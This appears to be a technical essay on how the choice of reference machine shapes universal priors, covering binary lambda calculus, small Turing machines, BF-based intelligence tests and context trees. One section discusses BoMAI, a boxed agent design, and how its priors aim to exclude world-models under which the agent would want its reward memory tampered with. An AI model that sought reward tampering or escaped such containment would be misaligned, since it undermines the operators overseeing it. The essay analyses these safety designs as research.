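$U$ is therefore universal, and the code $\hat{M}$ serves as the compiler for whatever machine $M$ imitates.

Most of $U$ is an interpreter that decodes terms. After reading 00, it decodes one term and turns it into a function. After reading 01, it decodes two terms and applies the first to the second. It counts a run of ones and takes the corresponding entry from a list of the current arguments.

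Tromp (2006), in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, also defined a monotone version of complexity, in which the partial output of an unfinished program counts. This is the version that a prior over sequences needs, and two small programs show what such a prior looks like. The identity, 0010, copies the rest of its input to the output. When the rest is coin tosses, the program behaves like a fair coin, which therefore has a weight of $2^{-4}$, or 1/16. An endless stream of ones takes more work:

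$$\lambda\,\bigl((\lambda\,1\,1)\,(\lambda\lambda\;1\;(\lambda\lambda\,1)\;(2\,2))\bigr).$$

The outer $\lambda$ discards the input, and the rest builds a pair whose first part is the bit 1 and whose second part is the same pair again. The code is 36 bits long. Counting only these two programs, the fair coin has $2^{32}$ times the prior weight of "always 1", and the data must begin with 32 ones before the two have equal weight.

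### How long is the self-interpreter?

Published figures for Tromp's interpreter differ because he has kept shortening it. In 2006 the interpreter had 210 bits and the whole of $U$ had 236. His later page, last updated in July 2024, gives a $U$ of 232 bits. The interpreter takes up 206 of these, the code for an application takes 2, and the final 24 are a term that makes any variable without a matching $\lambda$ loop for ever. In May 2026 he posted a 170-bit self-interpreter on Hacker News. He didn't say there whether it could replace the interpreter inside $U$, so 232 is still the figure for the complete machine.

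In 2006 Tromp conjectured that his 210-bit interpreter was the shortest for any binary form of lambda calculus. Later, shorter interpreters refute this. But a shorter interpreter doesn't change the prior, because all correct versions of $U$ give the same output for the same input. The interpreter's length only measures how compactly the language can describe itself.

A language can also be rigged to have a short self-interpreter. In a June 2025 discussion on Hacker News, one commenter imagined a language in which the empty program is a self-interpreter and every other program runs as Python. Another asked whether a well-chosen primitive could shorten the interpreter by hiding its complexity. Tromp replied that he judges a language by total program length over a large set of tasks, such as the main theorems of algorithmic information theory and programs that print enormous numbers. This is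 a better test than interpreter length alone, but somebody has to choose the tasks, and none of his involves an agent that acts on its surroundings.

### Two combinators

Combinatory logic does without variables. Its terms contain only the symbols $S$ and $K$ and applications of one term to another, with two rules:

$$K\,M\,N = M, \qquad S\,M\,N\,L = M\,L\,(N\,L).$$

The identity function is $S\,K\,K$, because $S\,K\,K\,x = K\,x\,(K\,x) = x$. A mechanical translation removes every $\lambda$ from a lambda term. It replaces $\lambda x.\,x$ with $S\,K\,K$, and $\lambda x.\,M$ with $K\,M$ if $x$ does not occur in $M$. If the function's body is an application, it replaces $\lambda x.(M\,N)$ with $S\,(\lambda x.M)\,(\lambda x.N)$ and then translates the two smaller functions. So combinatory logic can compute whatever lambda calculus can.

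In Tromp's binary combinatory logic, $S$ is 00, $K$ is 01 and an application is 1 followed by its two parts. A term with $n$ symbols has $n-1$ applications and takes $3n-1$ bits. The identity is $S\,K\,K$, coded as 1 1 00 01 01, which takes 8 bits compared with 4 in lambda calculus. $K$, which is also the encoding of true, takes 2 bits compared with 7 in lambda calculus. The identity is therefore shorter than $K$ in lambda calculus but longer in combinatory logic.

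Large programs tend to be longer in combinators than in lambda calculus, because removing each $\lambda$ adds several copies of $S$ and $K$. In 2006 the shortest self-interpreter that Tromp had for combinatory logic was 263 bits, against 210 for lambda calculus. A language called iota has a single combinator from which both $S$ and $K$ can be built, but Tromp says that it is much less concise than the code with two. He would rather add a few combinators than remove any. The language with the fewest primitives therefore does not have the shortest programs, and someone who wants the simplest language has to choose between few primitives and short programs.

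Tromp also measured the distance between his two languages. A 130-bit prefix makes the lambda machine run any combinator program, and a combinator of 617 bits does the reverse. Hence

$$K_\lambda(x) \le K_{SK}(x) + 130, \qquad K_{SK}(x) \le K_\lambda(x) + 617.$$

Both numbers are upper bounds from 2006, and shorter compilers may exist. But these bounds allow the two priors to differ by a factor of up to $2^{617}$, or about $10^{185}$, on some strings, even though the two languages are among the most closely related anyone has proposed. A two-way compiler test that counts them as close on Tromp's figures must allow compilers of about 600 bits, and the dogmatic machine for "do nothing" would very probably pass that test.

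### Chaitin's Lisp

Chaitin obtained explicit constants before Tromp did, using a version of Lisp. A Lisp program is a nested list in brackets. For example, `(car (cdr x))` drops the first item of the list $x$ and takes the first of what remains. Chaitin added instructions for reading bits and expressions from the input, and one called "try", which runs another program under a limit on its resources.

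Tromp quotes Chaitin, who prefers Lisp because he finds pure lambda calculus beautiful but too slow for running programs. Tromp disagrees. He blames the slowness on the habit of writing numbers in unary, as in the numeral for 2 above, and points out that programmers can use binary instead.

We can compare the two languages on a theorem about pairs. Let $x^*$ be a shortest program for $x$. One way to describe both $x$ and $y$ is to give $x^*$ and then describe $y$ with the help of $x^*$:

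$$K(x, y) \le K(x) + K(y \mid x^*) + c.$$

The constant $c$ is the length of a program that reads the two descriptions and combines them. In Chaitin's Lisp this program takes 2,872 bits, or 2,104 with an additional built-in instruction. Tromp's 2006 program took 2,288 bits, although it built an equivalent of "try" from scratch, and his later page gives 657. Part of the drop from 2,288 to 657 may come from a change in the definition, which no longer requires a program to return its unread input.

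Chaitin's extra instruction saved 768 bits, and this count excludes the instruction itself because it belongs to the machine. A user of Lisp has to decide which instructions to build in, and each one moves complexity from programs into the reference machine. Notation also affects program length. At 8 bits per character, the word "lambda" takes 48 bits, while Tromp's code encodes it in 2.

### What explicit constants provide

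With the machine fixed, theorems that normally end in "plus a constant" give actual numbers. When the input has an end marker, the complexity of a string is at most its length plus 4, because a program can copy its input. For a string written twice in a row, the bound is the length of one copy plus 66. Without an end marker, the string must be encoded together with its length, and the bound is the length of that encoding plus 338 (413 in 2006). Tromp has also bounded his machine's halting probability. Its first three binary digits are zero and the fourth or fifth is a one, so between 1/32 and 1/8 of random programs produce a finished output.

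We can put such numbers into the error bound for prediction. Tromp has a 176-bit program, which needs no end marker, for the infinite sequence with a 1 at each prime position and a 0 elsewhere. A Solomonoff predictor based on his machine would therefore make a total error of at most $176 \ln 2$, or about 122, on this sequence. If the machine is unspecified, the bound is finite but unknown.

Tromp (2026), in *The Largest Number Representable in 64 Bits*, argues that lambda calculus also leaves less room for manipulation than Turing machines do. Using Turing machines requires choosing the number of symbols and tapes, how the head moves and how the machine signals that it has stopped. Lambda calculus requires none of these choices, and its programs are much shorter. The shortest lambda term Tromp cites that exceeds Loader's number, a famously large number, has 1,850 bits, while the shortest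 such Turing machine has 24,360. That Turing machine contains an interpreter for lambda calculus, which accounts for part of the difference.

He calls both systems "maximally non-cheating", where cheating means designing a language to get the results one wants. But he says that nobody can formalise the distinction and that we can only recognise cheating afterwards. His verdict has some independent support for lambda calculus, which is old and which Church developed with no interest in program length, but none for the binary code, which Tromp designed in 2004 to make programs short. In the 2026 paper he grants that the largest output of an $n$-bit lambda term depends too much on lambda calculus and its code.

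### The choices that remain

Four decisions are left after we choose lambda calculus, and each affects the prior.

1. **The bits.** Tromp represents 0 by true and 1 by false. True has 7 bits and false has 6, because the variable 2 is a bit longer than the variable 1. Changing the stream of ones above into a stream of zeros means replacing one false by true, and the program grows from 36 bits to 37. By this measure "always 1" is twice as probable as "always 0". With the opposite convention, which would be just as easy to define, "always 0" is twice as probable.

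2. **The variables.** Variable $i$ takes $i+1$ bits. Tromp uses a different code for whole numbers elsewhere, the Levenshtein code, which records the length of a number before the number itself. It would work equally well for variables. Variable 20 would then take 12 bits instead of 21, but variable 2 would take 4 instead of 3. The stream of ones would have 38 bits and the stream of zeros 40, so the odds between them would change from 2:1 to 4:1.

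3. **The order of evaluation.** When a term allows several computation steps, somebody has to say which comes first. BusyBeaverWiki's *Lambda Calculus* notes that a term has at most one normal form, but that some orders may never reach it. Take $(\lambda x.\lambda y.\,y)\,\Omega$. If the outer function goes first, it throws $\Omega$ away and the result is $\lambda y.\,y$. If the machine insists on finishing the argument first, it runs for ever. Tromp's definition avoids the problem by asking only whether a normal form exists, but a language that evaluates arguments first would give the program no output.

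4. **The lists.** Tromp marks the end of a list with false. He notes that the logician H. P. Barendregt chose the identity instead, which requires a much more complicated expression to process a list that may be empty.

Even the small odds in the first two examples can decide what AIXI does, because it takes the higher-scoring action however small the margin. The choice of how random bits reach a program can affect more than the odds. *Lambda Calculus Prior*, an online essay, defines a prior by sampling a lambda term at random, with shorter terms more likely, and running it. If the term prints 110 and then gets stuck waiting for input, the prior accepts 110 and supplies another random term.

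The essay's author suspects, but has not proved, that this prior is not universal, because a random term only sometimes works as a coin toss. Suppose that a random term represents the bit 0 with probability 1/8, represents the bit 1 with probability 1/8, and is otherwise unusable. A program that imitates a fair coin then gives a particular string of $n$ bits a probability of $2^{-3n}$ instead of $2^{-n}$. The loss grows with every bit, whereas a universal prior may lose only a fixed factor over the whole sequence. Replies to the essay suggest repairs, such as treating each term as a rule that computes the probability of the next bit. Tromp's machine avoids the problem by passing raw bits to the program. So "a prior based on lambda calculus" is not yet a definite proposal, even for prediction.

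### Lambda calculus for an agent

Tromp's definitions cover strings, sequences and terms, and *Lambda Calculus Prior* deals only with prediction. Neither specifies actions or rewards or tests its language for the indifference and dogmatic priors that make AIXI perform badly. It is unclear whether anyone else has.

An interactive version would not be hard to define. When Tromp measures the complexity of one object given another, he passes the second object to the program as an extra argument. The extra argument could be the list of actions so far, with $\Omega$ in place of the future ones:

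$$U(p : \Omega)\,(a_1 \ldots a_k : \Omega) = (e_1 \ldots e_k : \ldots).$$

A program $p$ would count as consistent with a history if this holds at every step $k$. A program that needs a later action to compute the current percept would run into $\Omega$ and never output the percept, so the rule about time order would hold automatically. The unread bits of $p$ would supply the chance events.

The resulting agent would strongly favor some environments before it had any evidence. Suppose that each percept is only a reward of 0 or 1. The term $\lambda\lambda\,1$ ignores the random bits and returns the list of actions, so it describes an environment that gives a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0. It is 6 bits long, so its weight is 1/64. A program for the opposite environment, which rewards action 0, has to go through the list and reverse each bit, and a straightforward one takes 70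 bits. A shorter program may exist, but on these figures the first environment is $2^{64}$ times as probable as the second, and the agent will probably begin with action 1. If the labels on the two actions were swapped, it would probably begin with the other one.

A few rewards will correct this preference if the agent can try both buttons. Whether the lambda prior also contains anything like the dogmatic threat depends on how much weight it gives to environments that punish untried actions forever. That weight is a sum over all programs, so no short calculation gives it. One could begin with the small programs. According to Tromp, busy beaver researchers have found the largest output that a program can produce for every size up to 36 bits. But the stream of ones already takes 36 bits, and an environment that watches the agent's actions and then cuts off its reward would take more.

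## Small Turing machines and priors that count states

A Turing machine is a table of rules, so the size of the table is another measure of simplicity. One could take the universal machine with the smallest table as the reference machine. Or one could do without a universal machine and give every Turing machine a weight that depends on the size of its table.

### A machine and its table

The machine works on a tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and its head reads one cell at a time. It is always in one of a fixed number of states, which are its only memory apart from the tape. For each combination of state and symbol, the table lists the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Here is a machine with two states, A and B, and two symbols:

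| State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | right | B |
| A | 1 | 1 | none | halt |
| B | 0 | 1 | left | A |
| B | 1 | 0 | right | B |

The machine starts in state A on a tape of zeros. It writes a 1, moves right and enters state B, then writes another 1, moves left and returns to state A. There it reads the first 1 and halts. If the output is the contents of every cell the head has visited, the machine prints 11.

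The run never uses the last rule. That rule could take any of ten forms, so ten different tables produce this run. Eight of the forms write one of the two symbols, move left or right, and go to one of the two states, and the other two write a symbol and halt. There are $(4n+2)^{2n}$ tables with $n$ states and two symbols, which gives $10^4$ for two states.

### The smallest universal machines

Claude Shannon asked in 1956 how small a universal Turing machine can be. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2011) surveys the results, which depend on what the tape may contain at the start.

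| Sense of "universal" | Tape outside the input | Small machines (states × symbols) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | blank | 15×2, 9×3, 6×4, 5×5, 4×6 |
| Semi-weak | one word repeated forever on one side | 5×4, 4×5 |
| Weak | words repeated forever on both sides | 6×2, 3×3, 2×4 |

A repeated word helps because a small machine usually stores its program on the tape, marks its place there and later has to erase the marks. If the tape holds endless copies of the program, the machine can move to a fresh copy and needs no rules for erasing. The weak machines are therefore small partly because some of their complexity is on the tape, which the count of states and symbols does not include.

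Some sizes are provably too small. No machine with two symbols and two or three states is universal if one of its rules must halt the machine. Pavlotskaya claimed the same for two states and three symbols, but Neary and Woods note that she published no proof.

In 2007 Stephen Wolfram offered $25,000 for settling whether one particular 2-state, 3-symbol machine is universal. Alex Smith, an undergraduate, won with a proof that the machine can carry out any computation if its tape starts with a suitable infinite, non-repeating pattern. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt objected that allowing such patterns might make machines that are plainly too weak count as universal, because the pattern could be doing the computing. The defence was that a simple procedure, not itself universal, generates the pattern. Smith's result doesn't contradict Pavlotskaya's claim, because that claim is about machines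 with a halting rule and Wolfram's machine has none.

### Short tables and long programs

The smallest universal machine may be a poor reference machine because a prior depends on the lengths of programs, and a small machine can need very long ones. Many of the record holders simulate other Turing machines only indirectly, through tag systems. A tag system repeatedly reads the first symbol of a string, appends a word determined by that symbol, and deletes the first two symbols. The weak machines in the table simulate Rule 110, which updates each cell in a row based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Rule 110 in turn simulates a kind of tag system. To run an ordinary program on such a machine, one has to translate it through every layer.

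The older translation into tag systems wrote the contents of a tape in unary, as a number of identical marks, so 20 bits of data could take a million marks. Neary and Woods found a more efficient translation, which reduced the slowdown from exponential to polynomial. AIXI's prior ignores running time, so speed alone would not matter to it, but length does, and even a modest increase in length can be too much. Suppose that a machine $W$ behaves like $U$ but accepts only programs in which every bit appears twice. Then

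$$K_W(x) = 2K_U(x).$$

$W$ can carry out any computation, which is all that the survey's definition requires. The invariance theorem also requires a fixed prefix that makes $W$ run the programs of $U$ unchanged. If two environments have complexities of 100 and 110 bits on $U$, the odds between them are $2^{10}$ on $U$ and $2^{20}$ on $W$, and the distortion grows without limit as the difference in complexity increases. Small machines are prone to this problem because they commonly encode each symbol of the machine they simulate as a block of their own symbols.

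The smallest weak machines never halt, so we also have to decide when a computation has finished and which part of the tape is the output. A single-tape machine has no separate tapes to supply program bits or actions. We could add them, but then the list of record holders would no longer apply.

Even if all this were settled, there would be no single smallest machine. The 6×4 and 4×6 machines both have 24 combinations of state and symbol. Neary and Woods' 4×5 machine and Watanabe's 5×4 machine both have 20, though counting only the rules each machine uses breaks that tie, 17 to 18. No way of measuring size can break every tie, because swapping two symbols throughout a table gives another table of the same size. If those symbols stand for two of the agent's actions, the two machines favour opposite actions, and their size gives no reason to prefer either.

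### Weighing each machine by its states

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses a prior defined without a universal machine. Its agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It maximises reward only within the current episode, which ends if anyone opens the door. The design is meant to ensure that the agent gains nothing from power over the outside world.

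BoMAI models its surroundings with Turing machines that have one tape for the agent's actions, another for coin tosses and a third for observations and rewards. Each machine may take $\ell$ computation steps per episode, plus a fixed allowance over its lifetime. The prior weight of a model whose machine has $S$ states is

$$w \;\propto\; S^{-2-\varepsilon}\,(c_1 S)^{-c_2 S}\,\beta^{\ell}.$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the design of the machines, and there are $(c_1 S)^{c_2 S}$ machines with $S$ states. So the $S$-state machines have a combined share of $S^{-2-\varepsilon}$, divided equally among them. The last factor, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, penalises slow models. If we ignore speed and $\varepsilon$, a two-state machine of the two-symbol kind described above has about 1,700 times the weight of a three-state one.

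The small positive number $\varepsilon$ keeps the entropy of the prior finite. The logarithm of the number of $S$-state machines grows like $S \log S$, so these machines contribute about $S^{-1-\varepsilon} \log S$ to the entropy, and the sum of these terms over $S$ is finite only if $\varepsilon$ is positive. BoMAI needs finite entropy because it hands control to a human explorer with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. Finite entropy limits the total amount it can expect to learn, so the probability of exploring tends to zero.

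An earlier draft used description length instead, weighting each machine by the Kolmogorov complexity of its table. A reader pointed out that this made the speed penalty almost useless. A short program can print an enormous table, and the draft did not count the time spent printing it. A model could therefore store answers for every sequence of actions in the first $N$ episodes and run quickly by looking them up. Storing them would lengthen the description by only a few lines of code and the bits needed to specify $N$. If the prior counts states, each stored answer lowers the model's weight. With two actions and 30 steps there are about a billion action sequences, so the table would need something like a billion states, and its weight would be negligible.

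### The No Grue assumption

The speed penalty is meant to exclude a model that experience might never refute. BoMAI ought to believe that its reward is what the operator types in, but it could instead believe that the reward is whatever the computer's memory contains a year later. The two models make the same predictions as long as nobody tampers with the memory, but an agent with the second model has a reason to get someone to tamper with it. Cohen and colleagues expect the second model to be slower, because it has to simulate events outside the room, and they want a penalty severe enough to rule it out.

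A model might avoid the penalty by predicting in the safe way at first and changing later. The No Grue assumption, named after Goodman's puzzle, is meant to exclude such cases. The assumption is roughly that a model which follows one rule until some date and another afterwards is no simpler than a model that keeps to one rule. Counting states makes this easier to assess, since we can ask how many states a machine needs to track the date and change its behaviour.

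The answer still depends on the kind of machine. An ordinary Turing machine has to build a clock out of states and tape, but a designer could give every machine a built-in clock and rules that refer to the time. Changing behaviour at a given time would then take few or no extra states. The No Grue assumption is therefore partly a claim that ordinary Turing machines are natural in having no built-in clock, and state counting relies on that claim but does not justify it.

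In a later version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues dropped both the assumption and the state-counting formula. The new prior penalises the memory a model uses during an episode, because they assume that modelling the outside world as well as the room takes more memory. They leave open how the weight depends on the machine's table, because their proof works for any choice with finite entropy. The guarantee that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as its human explorer needs a prior that gives some weight to the true environment, but it doesn't need state counting.

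### How the universal machine returns

State counting does not entirely avoid the choice of a universal machine. Some machines with few states are universal, and such a machine can read a program from the tape of coin tosses and run it. Its predictions are then those of a universal mixture that uses the same machine as its reference machine.

Suppose an environment needs 1,000 states, but a 500-bit program on a small universal machine can reproduce it. For two-symbol machines, specifying one table with 1,000 states takes about 24,000 bits. If the universal machine has 30 states, specifying its table takes about 420 bits, and the coin tosses produce the right program with a probability of $2^{-500}$. The universal machine running this program therefore has a far higher prior weight than the 1,000-state machine, unless the speed penalty cancels the advantage. For complicated but regular environments,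 a state-counting prior would rely mainly on small universal machines. This is close to choosing a reference machine by the size of its table, with all the ties described above.

The prior also depends on how many symbols and tapes the machines have, since more symbols allow fewer states. Nobody appears to have designed it with the bad priors of Leike and Hutter in mind. A threat against disobedience needs extra states, so state counting does not favour it as the dogmatic machine does. But many random tables get stuck, and in the later version of BoMAI a machine that stops reading actions counts as giving zero reward from then on. An untried action may call on rules that the agent has never tested, and some of the surviving models will get stuck there. BoMAI's protection against this is the human explorer, who can try the action regardless of what the agent believes.

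### Running every small machine

Jean-Paul Delahaye, Hector Zenil, Fernando Soler-Toscano and colleagues take a more experimental approach. They run all the Turing machines of a given size on a blank tape and count how often each string comes out:

$$D(n)(s) = \frac{\text{number of } n\text{-state machines that halt with output } s}{\text{number of } n\text{-state machines that halt}}.$$

These counts favour simple outputs because the rules a run doesn't use can take any value, so a run that uses fewer rules occurs in more tables. A run that uses $r$ rules before it halts occurs in every table that contains those rules, which is a fraction $(4n+2)^{-r}$ of all tables. With five states, each rule has 22 possibilities, so each rule used counts for $\log_2 22$, or about 4.5 bits. The count therefore resembles a universal prior in which program length is the number of rules used.

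The group then converts frequency into complexity using the coding theorem. By this theorem, $K(s)$ and $-\log_2 m(s)$ differ by at most a constant, where $m(s)$ is the probability that a universal machine prints $s$ from random input. They use $D(n)$ to approximate $m$. They mainly target short strings, because ordinary compression programs perform poorly on them.

*Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues, 2012) reports the largest experiment considered here, which covered the $22^{10}$, or about 27 trillion, machines with five states and two symbols. Symmetries reduced the number that needed separate treatment to about 9.7 trillion. Of these, 42 per cent had no halting rule and could be discarded at once. The rest took 18 days on 25 processors.

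The machines produced 99,608 different strings, including every string of up to 11 bits and all but two of the 12-bit strings. The most frequent were 1 and 0, followed by 11, 10, 01 and 00. Among the 128 strings of seven bits, the most frequent were 1111111 and 0000000, followed by 1111110 and its variants, then 1010101 and 0101010. The least frequent were 1110100, 1101000, 0010111 and 0001011. Most people would probably agree that the most frequent strings are simpler than the least frequent ones.

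The absolute values are less intuitive. The string 1011 had a frequency of about 0.0033, which corresponds to 8.3 bits, and 10111011 had a frequency of about $4.6 \times 10^{-7}$, or 21 bits. Repeating four bits added nearly 13 bits of complexity, although an ordinary programming language needs only a short instruction to repeat something. Small tables have little room for such an instruction, so they can exploit only very simple regularities.

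### The time limit

A machine that has not halted yet may still halt later. For four-state machines, the longest run that halts takes 107 steps, so any machine that runs longer never halts. Soler-Toscano and colleagues believed the limit for five states was 47,176,870 steps, but running every machine that long was impractical, so they stopped at 500. An online collaboration proved in 2024 that 47,176,870 is correct.

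To check this limit, they ran about 12 billion machines for 5,000 steps and found only 50 that halted after step 500. They also fitted an exponential curve to the running times, which put the chance that a halting machine runs for more than 500 steps at about $6 \times 10^{-173}$. That estimate cannot be right, because it would make the 50 late machines practically impossible. Those 50 are about one in 100 million of the machines that halted. This share is far too small to affect the common strings, but it is about ten times the frequency of the rarest string in the results, so the bottom of the ranking is less reliable than the top.

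### Agreement between simple models

Soler-Toscano and colleagues compared their five-state results with earlier ones for four states. The four-state frequencies accounted for 99.23 per cent of the variation in the five-state frequencies, and the rank correlation was 0.93. But of the 1,832 strings that both sets produced, 20 had ranks that differed by at least 600 places. All 20 had tied with other strings in the four-state ranking.

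Based on these figures, the ranking appears stable as the machines grow by one state. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because both rankings put short strings before long ones and a few very short strings dominate the correlation of frequencies. Both experiments also use the same kind of table, tape and output rule, so they do not test whether a different kind of machine would produce a similar ranking.

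*On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (2007) compares the outputs of Turing machines with two states and two symbols with those of elementary cellular automata (the 256 rules that include Rule 110). It cuts the outputs into short pieces and counts how often each piece occurs. For four-bit pieces, it reports that the two frequency distributions converge. It also reports that strings differing only by reversal, or by exchanging 0 and 1, fell into the same complexity class.

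The second finding is weak evidence. The full set of small Turing machines contains the mirror image of every machine and a version with the symbols exchanged, and the same is true of the cellular automata. If the starting conditions are equally symmetrical, a string must be as frequent as its reversal and as the string with its 0s and 1s exchanged. These symmetries group the 16 four-bit strings into only six classes, so the agreement concerns the frequencies of six classes.

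Still, nobody designed Turing machines or cellular automata to agree on the ranking of four-bit strings, so their agreement makes it less likely that the ranking is an accident of one formalism. It also counts against machines such as $U_{\text{bad}}$, which favour a string for reasons specific to their own design.

But both models work on a line of cells, apply one small set of local rules everywhere, and usually start from a regular background. The background alone can change the ranking. Soler-Toscano and colleagues counted each machine on a tape of zeros and on a tape of ones to avoid favoring either symbol. On a tape that starts as 010101..., a machine that crosses four cells without changing them prints 0101 or 1010, and it has to rewrite two cells to print 0000. The weakly universal machines need a patterned tape, so the example is not merely contrived.

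Müller's relabelling argument applies here too, so agreement between the models is no reason to prefer their labelling of the outputs. A better reason for preferring it is that people devised both models for other purposes and find their outputs simple.

*On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* also finds similar frequencies in several sets of real-world data and suggests that nature may perform the same kind of computation. If so, a prior based on small machines would suit our world because of how the world works, not because the machines are neutral. Similar frequencies of four-bit pieces are weak evidence for this, since many processes produce long runs of identical bits.

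The machines in these experiments run on a blank tape and take no input, so the counts do not cover environments that respond to an agent's actions. The method also soon becomes impractical as states are added. There are about 3,600 times as many six-state machines as five-state ones, so repeating the experiment with six states would take nearly two centuries on the 2012 hardware.

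## Machines used in experiments

Running every machine of a given size becomes impractical at about six states, so researchers who wanted longer programs have drawn them at random. This works poorly in a language like Python, because a random string of characters is almost never a valid program, so nearly all samples would have to be discarded. Programs that loop forever without printing anything also waste computing time. Several groups have therefore used versions of the same tiny language, in which almost any string of symbols runs.

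### A language with eight instructions

Urban Müller (not the Müller who tried to rank machines) created the language BF in 1993. A BF program works on a tape of cells that hold whole numbers, and a pointer marks the current cell.

| Symbol | Effect |
|---|---|
| `>` and `<` | move the pointer right or left |
| `+` and `-` | add 1 to the cell or subtract 1 |
| `,` | read the next input symbol into the cell |
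| `.` | write the cell to the output |
| `[` | start a loop if the cell is not zero, otherwise skip it |
| `]` | return to the start of the loop |

The range of a cell is part of the reference machine, because it can change what a program prints, and each experimenter has to choose it. For example, `+[.++]` sets a cell to 1 and then repeatedly prints it and adds 2. If a cell can count up to 255 before it returns to 0, the program prints odd numbers forever, starting with 1, 3, 5 and 7. If it can count only up to 4, the program prints 1 and 3 and then stops, because adding 2 to 3 brings the cell back to 0.

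### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

The Legg-Hutter score averages over infinitely many environments, so nobody can compute it exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) estimates it by drawing BF programs at random and using each one as an environment. The estimate is called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

In every cycle, the test puts the agent's action and a history of its earlier actions on the program's input tape and runs the program. The first symbol on the output tape is the reward, rescaled to lie between −100 and +100, and the next symbol is the observation. The program `,..`, for instance, copies an action to the output twice, so it gives higher rewards for actions with higher numbers. The agent's score is its average total reward over $N$ sampled programs:

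$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat V_{p_i}^{\pi}.$$

The formula needs no weights because short programs come up more often in the sample. It also avoids the need to find the shortest program for an environment, which would take a great deal of computation. An older test, the C-test, had to run more than two trillion programs to establish the complexity of a single 15-symbol program.

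Legg and Veness added an instruction to BF, `%`, that writes a random symbol to the current cell, since otherwise every environment would be deterministic. They allowed each program 1,000 computation steps per cycle and discarded any program that exceeded the limit. A program's turn ends if it tries to write more output than the cycle requires, so a loop that prints for ever does no harm. With these rules, about 90 per cent of programs finish each cycle with an output. The test also deletes pointless code such as `+-`, and rejects programs that never read an action or never write anything.

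The test also includes the symmetry discussed among the criteria for a good machine. A random bit at the start of each program determines whether its rewards change sign, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero.

Legg and Veness tested six agents. Random ignores everything it observes. Freq tracks the average reward of each action and usually takes the best one, regardless of its observations. Three agents use Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation. Q(0) is the simplest, Q(λ) also passes credit back to earlier actions, and HLQ(λ) adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI approximates AIXI with a learned model and simulated futures.

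With five symbols and trials of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked, from lowest score to highest, Random, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI. Random scored zero, as it should. In shorter trials the learning agents scored less, and MC-AIXI no longer ranked first because its complex model learns slowly. The other agents kept their order. Allowing MC-AIXI more simulations always raised its score.

### How far the ranking depends on the machine

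Legg and Veness got qualitatively the same results when they repeated the test with 2, 10 and 20 symbols, longer observations, the reward and observation in reverse order, and a higher step limit. They concluded that a fairly simple and natural machine gives sensible results, but called this a single data point, since BF was "the first and only reference machine that we tried".

All these variants are still BF, with the same instructions and kind of tape. Legg and Veness expected that a machine like Lisp would favour environments built from lists, and one like Prolog, a language for logical deduction, would favour environments with logical rules. They suggested trying the C-test's machine, which has three registers instead of a tape. A brief search found no later study that ran the AIQ test on an unrelated machine, though one may exist.

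The proof by Hibbard that such a score needs a restricted machine uses a simple construction. Choose any environment $\mu$ and any number $n$, and build a machine on which the one-bit program 1 runs $\mu$. A program of $n+1$ zeros followed by $p$ runs $p$ on an ordinary universal machine, and all other programs run for ever. Then $\mu$ has a weight of 1/2 and all other environments together have less than $2^{-n}$, so with rewards between 0 and 1,

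$$\tfrac12 V_\mu^\pi \;\le\; \Upsilon(\pi) \;<\; \tfrac12 V_\mu^\pi + 2^{-n}.$$

For $n = 10$, an agent that is perfect in $\mu$ but gets no reward elsewhere scores at least 0.5, while one that gets no reward in $\mu$ but is perfect elsewhere scores less than 0.001.

Nobody would choose this machine for a test, but every machine has a milder form of the problem. A finite number of environments always determines nearly all of the score, so a few lucky early moves in simple environments can count for more than skill in difficult ones. In the AIQ test, almost 40 per cent of the environments come from programs of ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness found programs of under five symbols uninteresting and many of those with 30 symbols incomprehensible.

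Hibbard also questioned whether simple environments should have the most weight. Preferring shorter programs makes sense in Solomonoff's method, where each program is a possible answer. But the programs in an intelligence test are questions, and longer ones tend to be harder, so they arguably deserve more weight. He recommended basing the test on an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, because numbers describe most of the physical world. BF fits this recommendation poorly because its only arithmetic is adding or subtracting 1.

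Legg and Veness judged the scores sensible because the agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher. This is a reasonable check that the test works, but it cannot show that BF is a better reference machine than any other that produces the same ranking of those agents.

### Context trees instead of programs

MC-AIXI, which won the long trials, predicts with context tree weighting, a method that assumes the next bit depends only on the last few bits. It does not use BF or any other universal machine to form its predictions. Like most practical approximations of AIXI, it replaces the class of all computable environments with a much narrower one.

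Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, describe its prior as a procedure for growing a tree. At the root, a coin toss decides whether to stop or split according to the most recent bit. Each new branch has its own coin toss, and a split there uses the bit one step further back, until the branch reaches a maximum depth $D$. Each finished branch gets a random probability $\theta$ that the next bit is 0. A tree that uses only the last bit needs one split and two stops, so its weight is 1/8 if $D$ is more than 1.

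There is an efficient way to average over all these trees. For a context $s$ (a particular run of recent bits), let $a_s$ and $b_s$ be the numbers of zeros and ones that have followed it, and let $P_{\text{KT}}$ be the probability of those bits averaged over $\theta$. Then

$$P^{s} = \tfrac12 P_{\text{KT}}(a_s, b_s) + \tfrac12 P^{0s} P^{1s}.$$

The first term covers the trees that stop at $s$, and the second covers those that extend one bit further back. At the greatest depth, the formula is just $P_{\text{KT}}$. The computing time for $n$ bits grows only in proportion to $nD$.

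The prior is exactly computable but handles some simple patterns badly. Suppose each bit copies the one 20 places earlier with 90 per cent probability. A short program can express this, but a context tree of depth 20 needs 1,048,575 splits, so its prior weight is $2^{-1{,}048{,}575}$. The method also has to learn the rule separately in each of about a million contexts. If the tree split first on the bit 20 places back, one split would be enough. The order in which the tree splits on earlier bits therefore has the same kind of effect as the choice of reference machine.

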